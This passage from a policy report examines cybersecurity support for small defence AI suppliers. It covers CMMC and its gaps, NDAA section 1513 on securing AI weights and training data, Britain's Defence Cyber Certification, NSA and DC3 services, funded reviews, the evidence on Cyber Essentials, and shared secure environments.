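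The Pentagon could match contractors' incident reports with their scores and certificates to find out whether certified companies report fewer incidents. If 5% of self-assessed companies and 2.5% of certified ones reported an incident in a year, a study would need about 900 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

The result would be hard to interpret because companies that sought a certificate early were probably more careful to begin with. They also keep better logs, so they notice break-ins that others miss and may report more incidents while suffering fewer. If the Pentagon restarts Phase II with too few assessors, it will have to put companies in some order. For a fairer test, it could draw lots among companies with similar data, then compare those assessed in the first year with those still waiting. Investigators would have to look for intrusions in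 both groups in the same way instead of relying on the companies' reports.

### What the standard leaves out, and section 1513

A small defence AI company with a perfect score would still have gaps, because NIST SP 800-171 covers only CUI and the systems that hold it. If the example company keeps the weights it trained before its first contract in a cloud folder outside the separate environment, an assessor has no reason to open that folder. The assessor also has no reason to open the notebook with the dusk method.

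The standard is also mainly about keeping information secret. It includes some protection against malicious code, but it doesn't require companies to sign models, trace training labels to the person who added them, or test whether anyone has tampered with the weights. It also doesn't limit how many times someone may query a model, or cover what happens when a drone lands where an adversary could recover it.

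Congress has told the Pentagon to fill part of this gap. In July 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act with a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys (Friedman, 2025, *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement*). In December the House and Senate agreed on a final text with what MeriTalk called major cybersecurity and AI amendments, and the president signed it as the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026.

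Section 1513 of the act requires a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI that the Pentagon acquires. Its definition of that AI includes source code, model weights, training data and the methods behind a model, so it would cover both the example company's weights and its algorithmic insights, whoever owns them. The framework must address dishonest insiders, poisoned data, tampering and theft, and set stricter requirements where the risk is greater. It applies to companies that develop, store or host such AI for the Pentagon, which would include a supplier of 25 people.

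This is much closer than anything in NIST SP 800-171 to what a small defence AI company needs to protect. But the section directs the Pentagon to write a framework, and suppliers will have no new duties until the Pentagon puts that framework into its contracts. The act called for a progress report to Congress by mid-June 2026.

The section also directs the Pentagon to build on existing schemes, including CMMC. Four weeks after the progress report was due, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC. An AI framework that extends the present version of CMMC would rely on self-assessment. An engineer can misjudge something as simple as a second login step, and it is harder to judge whether anyone could poison the training data.

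Cost could become a problem here too. If the framework adds 30 requirements for AI and each takes 40 hours, the example company would have to spend another $120,000. The framework could reasonably start with a few measures, such as encrypting the weights, logging every copy and signing each release. The example company's plan already includes the first two, at about $9,200 a year.

### Britain's certificate

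The UK moved towards outside checks at about the time the United States was preparing to step back from them. The Ministry of Defence had long relied on suppliers to fill in a questionnaire about themselves for each contract. In 2025 it launched Defence Cyber Certification with IASME, which also runs the Cyber Essentials scheme. For the new certification, independent bodies check a supplier against Defence Standard 05-138.

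| | CMMC | Defence Cyber Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 1 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Size of the requirements | 15 at Level 1, 110 at Level 2, 134 at Level 3 | A handful at Level 0, about 100 at Level 1, about 140 at Levels 2 and 3 |
| Who checks | The company itself at Levels 1 and 2 during the suspension | An outside certification body |
| How long it lasts | One year at Level 1, three years at Level 2 | Three years, with a yearly confirmation |
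| What it mainly protects | Government information | The supplier's whole organisation, including its ability to keep working |

The last row matters most to an AI company. Because the British standard covers the organisation, a supplier cannot so easily leave its own model weights out of scope, and ransomware that stops deliveries counts as a failure even if no secret leaks. That answers one of Davies's complaints about CMMC, but the standard still has no specific rules for model weights or poisoned data.

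Level 0 is also useful because a five-person startup can get an independent certificate for very basic protections, then move to higher levels as its contracts become more sensitive.

A British equivalent of the example company would still have to prepare evidence for roughly 100 controls at Level 1. The scheme was voluntary at its launch, so it has not yet had to process thousands of reluctant suppliers by a fixed date, as CMMC was about to do. It is also too new for anyone to know whether certified suppliers lose less data. For a company that sells in both countries, holding one certificate does little to help it get the other, although much of the underlying work is the same. If the Pentagon adopts its task force's idea of giving credit for other frameworks, the British certificate would be an obvious candidate, and a startup with the equivalent of one and a half engineers available for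 security could prepare its evidence once for both schemes.

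## Results of free services, grants and funded reviews

Governments that set security rules for small defence suppliers also give some of them free or cheap help. In the United States, most of this help is available only once a company starts working with the Pentagon, while Britain also helps technology startups that have no military customer. Both governments publish figures on programme activity, but little evidence that participating companies lose less data.

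### What NSA offers

NSA, the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, has four services for defence companies. A company may take one or all of them.

- An address filter, known as protective DNS. Before a laptop opens a website, it has to look up where the address leads. The filter refuses the lookup if the address is on a list of malicious or suspicious ones. This can keep an engineer away from a fake login page, or stop malware from contacting whoever controls it.
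- Scanning of internet-facing systems. The service finds the company's machines that outsiders can see, checks them for known flaws and ranks the results by urgency.
- Automated penetration testing. An AI-powered program attacks the company's internal network as an outsider or a dishonest employee might, then repeats the attack to check each repair.
- Threat intelligence. NSA shares unpublished information about attacks on defence companies and takes questions about it.

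To join, a company needs an active Pentagon contract or subcontract, or access to non-public Pentagon information. The example company qualifies through its work for the drone maker. Companies enrol with one simple form, and NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* claims that the process can take less than 30 minutes. The owner of a parts maker with 8 to 32 staff told NSA (2024) that setting up the filter took 15 minutes.

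The services are probably still free. The Pentagon pays for them, and in July 2026 NSA still advertised them under the heading "At No Cost To DoD Contractors". By August the heading was "Available to DoW Contractors", with no mention of price. But in September bwtech, a startup incubator in Maryland, was still telling its clients that the services were free. Founders should confirm the price before budgeting.

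NSA's services cover a small part of what a company has to do. The agency's leaflet for contractors, *National Security Agency Cybersecurity Services* (2024), links them to four of the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. The filter cannot block an address that nobody has yet found suspicious. The penetration test examines internal networks, so it would miss most of the example company's 375 cloud accounts. The scan would probably be more useful, because it could find a forgotten test site before an AI attack tool did.

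### Other help in the United States

The Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3) describes its services in *DoD Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Services*. It works with a commercial provider that monitors a company's network traffic in real time and, if the company wants, blocks malicious traffic. DC3 can also lead a structured review of a company's security or simulate an attack, including by sending fake phishing emails. In another programme, outside researchers look for flaws in a company's public systems and report them. DC3's 2026 list also includes ENSITE, a dashboard of current threats.

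The main programme is free, but members need a digital certificate for encrypted email, which costs a few hundred dollars, according to the contracting news site ExecutiveGov.

Automatic blocking would help the example company between Friday evening and Monday morning, when nobody reads its alerts. But DC3's provider can see only traffic that crosses the company's own network, so it would miss an attacker who signs in to one of the company's cloud services from outside that network.

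CSIS lists state programmes in Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon that can help pay for CMMC compliance. The Massachusetts and Oregon programmes have "manufacturing" in their names, so a software company may need to check whether it qualifies. CSIS does not report how many companies have received grants or what they achieved with them.

### British reviews and certificates

Britain's main offer is the Secure Innovation Security Review. An approved security professional visits the company, compares its practices with a framework from NPSA and NCSC, writes a report and checks on progress six months later. The review costs £3,000, of which the company pays £500.

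The other offers concern Cyber Essentials, a certificate that covers five basics: firewalls, secure settings, user access, protection against malware, and updates. At the ordinary level, a company answers a questionnaire and an outside body verifies the answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests of the company's systems. Both certificates last a year.

| Offer | Who may apply | What the company gets | Status |
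|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Innovation Security Review | British companies with fewer than 250 people in listed sectors, including AI and defence | The review, plus a £300 voucher for Cyber Essentials | Open until 31 January 2027 |
| NCSC Funded Cyber Essentials Programme | Companies with up to 49 people, including those applying AI to defence and security | About 20 hours with an adviser and a free check for Cyber Essentials Plus | Closed to AI and other emerging technologies since late March 2025 |
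| Northern Ireland version | Defence companies and AI developers there with up to 49 people | Free help with basic protections | Three places left in December 2025 |

The details come from Innovate UK Business Connect's *Secure Innovation Security Reviews* and *NCSC Funded Cyber Essentials Programme*, and from *NI Cyber Essentials Funded Programme* (2025), a notice on Northern Ireland's business website.

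The closed programme suited small defence AI companies best, because it was aimed almost exactly at them and gave them someone to help with the work, but it accepted their applications for less than five months. A security review produces recommendations but does not include a penetration test or money to fix problems. A company that already knows it needs managed laptops might do better to spend its £500 on them.

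The current round offers more than 300 grants, first come, first served, and the government hopes to reach up to 1,000 companies by 2029. At £2,500 each, 1,000 reviews would cost the government £2.5 million.

### Blocked addresses and prevented thefts

More than 1,000 partners had signed up for NSA's services by May 2024. NSA says the US defence industry has more than 100,000 companies, so the services reached about 1% of them or less, because the partners include large internet service providers. By November 2024 the filter had blocked 4 billion lookups or other suspicious events, and the services had found more than 30,000 serious flaws.

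The count of 4 billion blocks is a poor measure of protection, because malware on one laptop that tries to contact its controller every minute will add more than 500,000 blocks in a year. The total is also hard to reconcile with the previous year's. SecurityWeek's *NSA Blocked 10 Billion Connections to Malicious and Suspicious Domains* describes NSA's report for 2023, and the figure NSA published a year later was only 4 billion. The two counts probably cover different users or periods.

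The 30,000 flaws are more informative, since each one could be fixed. They average about 30 per partner, though big partners with thousands of machines probably account for most of them. NSA does not report how many the companies fixed. It claims that the scanning has disrupted state-backed campaigns and that its threat intelligence has helped stop active attacks, but gives no number for either.

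The results British officials have published are mostly participants' opinions. In *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property* (2025), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reports that 98% of participants in a 2023 pilot of the funded reviews felt able to identify threats to their business afterwards, and the same share promised to do more about security. The announcement also quotes the security minister as saying that 98% of businesses lack the knowledge to identify threats, but he may have mistakenly reversed the pilot's result.

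Business West's *New secure innovation service earns strong endorsement* quotes a company that found its reviewer "very knowledgeable". The review was probably good, but the company's satisfaction doesn't show that it prevented a theft. The follow-up visits could provide better evidence if Innovate UK published how many recommendations companies had carried out after six months. When there are more eligible applicants than grants, it could also choose among them at random, then compare the companies it reviewed with those it turned away.

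NPSA's figures suggest that companies have many security weaknesses for the reviews to find. According to the announcement, 39% of companies have only one security measure in place, and 55% do not screen new employees.

### The insurance evidence for Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is the only one of these programmes with a published comparison between users and non-users. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) used a survey by the research firm Pye Tait of 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Certificate holders were more worried about attacks, rating their concern at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the others. Both groups were about equally confident in their understanding of security, and the evaluators took this as a sign of overconfidence.

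The survey did not measure whether certified organisations suffered fewer attacks. The evaluators considered this too difficult, because an organisation may go years without a successful attack and may not admit to one when it happens.

Insurance records supply some of the missing evidence. The evaluation cites an NCSC finding that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same cyber insurance policy. *Cyber Essentials scheme*, the government's overview of the certificate, now gives a figure of 92%. If uncertified organisations made 50 claims per 1,000 organisations in a year, certified ones would make 10 per 1,000 under the first figure and four under the second. The government's summaries do not give the number of claims, so the difference between 80% and 92% could be due to chance.

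The certificate probably does not account for the whole result. Organisations that seek one may already be more careful, as the evaluators acknowledge. British organisations with a turnover under £20 million can get cyber insurance free with the certificate, according to NCC, a British engineering research centre. This could also distort the result, because a company that never chose or paid for its policy may forget to claim on it.

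For a small defence AI company, the bigger problem is that insurance claims do not capture undetected espionage. A company claims for ransomware or fraud because it notices them, but it will not claim if an intelligence service quietly copies its model weights. DSIT itself warns that Cyber Essentials does not deal with advanced, targeted attacks. The insurance data is decent evidence that the five basic controls reduce ordinary crime, which is reason enough to adopt them, but it is almost no evidence about espionage.

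Few small companies have the certificate. In the year to early 2023, 3.8% of British businesses with 10 to 49 staff were certified, compared with 30.8% of those with 250 or more. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* puts the share at under 1%, but that is out of more than 5 million eligible organisations, most of them presumably tiny. Government contracts drive much of the demand. Of the certificate holders surveyed, 35% said their main reason for first getting one was that a contract required it. Free help may therefore reach few startups until a customer requires the certificate.

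### From founding to first contract

If the example company took two years to win its first contract, it would have had something worth stealing for most of that time. A British company at the same stage could have had more help.

| Stage | What an attacker could steal | American help | Help for a British equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founders have an idea | Algorithmic insights | Published advice | Published advice and an online action plan |
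| The model works but has no buyer | Model weights and source code too | Published advice, perhaps a state grant | Part-funded review and voucher |
| Talks with the drone maker | Perhaps the Army's plans too | NSA services, if the company receives non-public Pentagon information | As before |
| First contract | Army video, camera drawings and test keys too | NSA and DC3 services | As before |

The gap in American support is widest at the second stage, when the company has a working model but little money and is not eligible for NSA's services. NSA tells companies that they become attractive targets once they sign a Pentagon contract, but Innovate UK Business Connect says that no business with valuable technology is "too early-stage to be of interest".

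The British view is more convincing, because an investor can ask to see the model before the company has any customers, and someone posing as an engineer only needs the company to be hiring. A contract makes a company more visible and gives it more to lose, so the risk probably rises at signing, but nobody has published figures on attacks before and after a first contract.

A startup without NSA's filter could probably get most of the same blocking from an ordinary commercial filter. NSA's own indicators accounted for about 140 million, or 3.5%, of the 4 billion events its filter had blocked, and the rest presumably came from commercial lists. A commercial filter would lack NSA's indicators, which may include the addresses that matter most to a company worried about spies.

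The company may also qualify for NSA's services earlier than its founders realise. A small research contract with the Army would be enough, and non-public requirements that the drone maker shares during negotiations might be too. It makes sense to apply on the day such a document arrives.

### Ready-made secure environments

The separate environment is the most expensive item in the example company's security plan, at about $78,000 in the first year. The Army is testing whether it can supply a ready-made one in a pilot called Next-Generation Commercial Operations in Defended Enclaves (NCODE), announced in *Army to pilot secure, cloud environment for small businesses* (U.S. Army, 2024). Outside providers run cloud systems that already meet many of the requirements for CUI, and small suppliers work inside them.

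In May 2026 eight providers won places on a $49 million contract that runs until May 2031, according to Washington Technology's *Army's NCODE pilot takes shape with eight-company cyber pool* (2026). By August only two were taking part. One of them, Exostar, explains in *A Standardized Pathway to Cybersecurity Compliance for the Defense Industrial Base* that the Army identifies suitable companies and the providers then contact them. The document is addressed to suppliers of Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, who pay nothing at first.

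The example company might not get into NCODE, which Summit 7 (2026), another of the eight providers, describes as a solution for businesses with 2 to 10 employees. The budget is also small. If the Army spent all $49 million on cloud bills of $3,000 a month, like the example company's, it could support about 270 companies for five years.

Even a company admitted to the system could not yet use it to develop software, its main work. The original plan in the U.S. Army's *Next-generation Commercial Operations in Defended Enclaves (NCODE)* (2024) included this, but the first two providers offer only office tools such as email and documents, with development tools to follow. The example company could keep the camera drawings there but would still need somewhere else to train its model on the Army's video.

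Dependence on the provider is another drawback. The offer of "no initial cost" does not specify later prices, and moving files and accounts to a competitor's system and learning to use it could take months. If a large contractor ran the environment instead, it might be able to see a supplier's code and costs while negotiating that supplier's next price. A startup should insist on holding its own encryption keys and on a written right to take its data elsewhere.

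A shared environment also gives attackers one place to find many companies' secrets. Suppose 300 companies each have a 5% chance of a breach in a year, so that on average 15 lose data. If they all move into a shared environment with a 1% chance of a breach that exposes everyone, the average falls to three. The Army might still reasonably prefer 15 scattered losses to a small chance of losing all 300 companies' data at once. Strict separation between customers inside the shared system would reduce the danger, and an outside team should test that separation before the Army adds hundreds of companies.

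### Shared security staff

A full-time security specialist would cost the example company about $200,000 a year. If three such companies shared one, each would pay about $67,000 and get 13 hours a week, slightly less than the 15 its plan requires. An experienced specialist would also be better than an engineer who has to learn the job between product deadlines.

Cummings (2026), in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, reports that a group representing universities also asked the Pentagon for more access to its compliance experts. According to Defense and Munitions, drafts of the 2026 defence act called for a strategy to support small contractors, and this strategy could include shared resources for assessments.

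Small companies can also share expertise through the IT firms that already serve many of them. Summit 7 argues that the government should certify such a firm once and let its clients rely on the result, instead of examining the same service again at each client. Summit 7 sells these services and would benefit from the change, but the current process does repeat work. Each client would still need its own check, since a certified provider can't stop an engineer from copying model weights to a personal drive.

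Sharing a specialist works badly in an emergency, because an AI-run campaign could attack all three companies on the same night and the specialist can help only one at a time. If the companies are competitors, the specialist would also know where each rival keeps its best ideas. Anyone who stole the specialist's login could try it at all three companies. Separate accounts for each company and a written order of priority would help, but two competing makers of drone software should probably not share a specialist.

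### Loans and grants before the first sale

The loans or grants that CSIS proposes could also pay for protections that no free service provides, such as encrypting a startup's model weights.

Many recipients will never become defence suppliers. If a grant pays the $78,000 for a separate environment and one company in five wins a contract, the government spends $390,000 for each supplier it gains. That could still be worthwhile if it keeps a useful model out of foreign hands, and the four companies without contracts may also have models worth protecting. But some of the money would go to founders who would have bought the protection anyway.

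A loan costs the government less, but a company that finds no customers is left in debt. Founders with four months of cash might well spend borrowed money on salaries if the terms allowed it. The government could instead pay a grant in two parts. A small first payment would cover managed laptops, passkeys and backups before the first contract, and the rest would come when the customer is ready to send CUI. By the example company's estimates, the first payment would be about $13,500, a sixth of the cost of a separate environment.

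### Earlier warnings and the state's view of the network

NSA could also let startups use its address filter and scans before they have a contract. Adding each company should cost NSA little, and startups don't need a security department to use either service. The filter suits them especially well because it blocks an address without anyone having to read a report.

Some founders will not want to share information about their business with an intelligence agency. NSA receives the lookup data from its filter and analyses it for signs of foreign attacks. The data can show which investor, supplier and job sites the staff have visited, though it does not contain the text of emails or documents. A startup hoping to sell to European armies might also have to explain the arrangement to them. In Britain, the report of a security review goes to selected people in the business department, Innovate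 UK, NPSA and NCSC.

The agencies have tried to make this easier to accept. NSA signs non-disclosure agreements and does not require participants to report incidents to it, although their contracts may require them to report incidents elsewhere. DC3 removes the company's identity before it passes threat information to other contractors, and one of its officials told ExecutiveGov that this had built trust. Founders who still object can buy a commercial filter instead.

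If NSA widened access, a foreign intelligence service could register an American startup, enrol it and look up its own malicious addresses to learn which ones NSA had discovered. It could do the same through a real contractor, but it would first have to win a contract or break into a company that had one. NSA might also need new legal authority, since its existing powers to exchange information with enrolled companies concern the defence industry.

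One solution would be to let an Army office or an established contractor sponsor a startup it is seriously considering. The sponsor would vouch for the startup to NSA, and the startup could use the filter while it was still negotiating. A startup that nobody in the defence industry had noticed yet would still have to protect itself.
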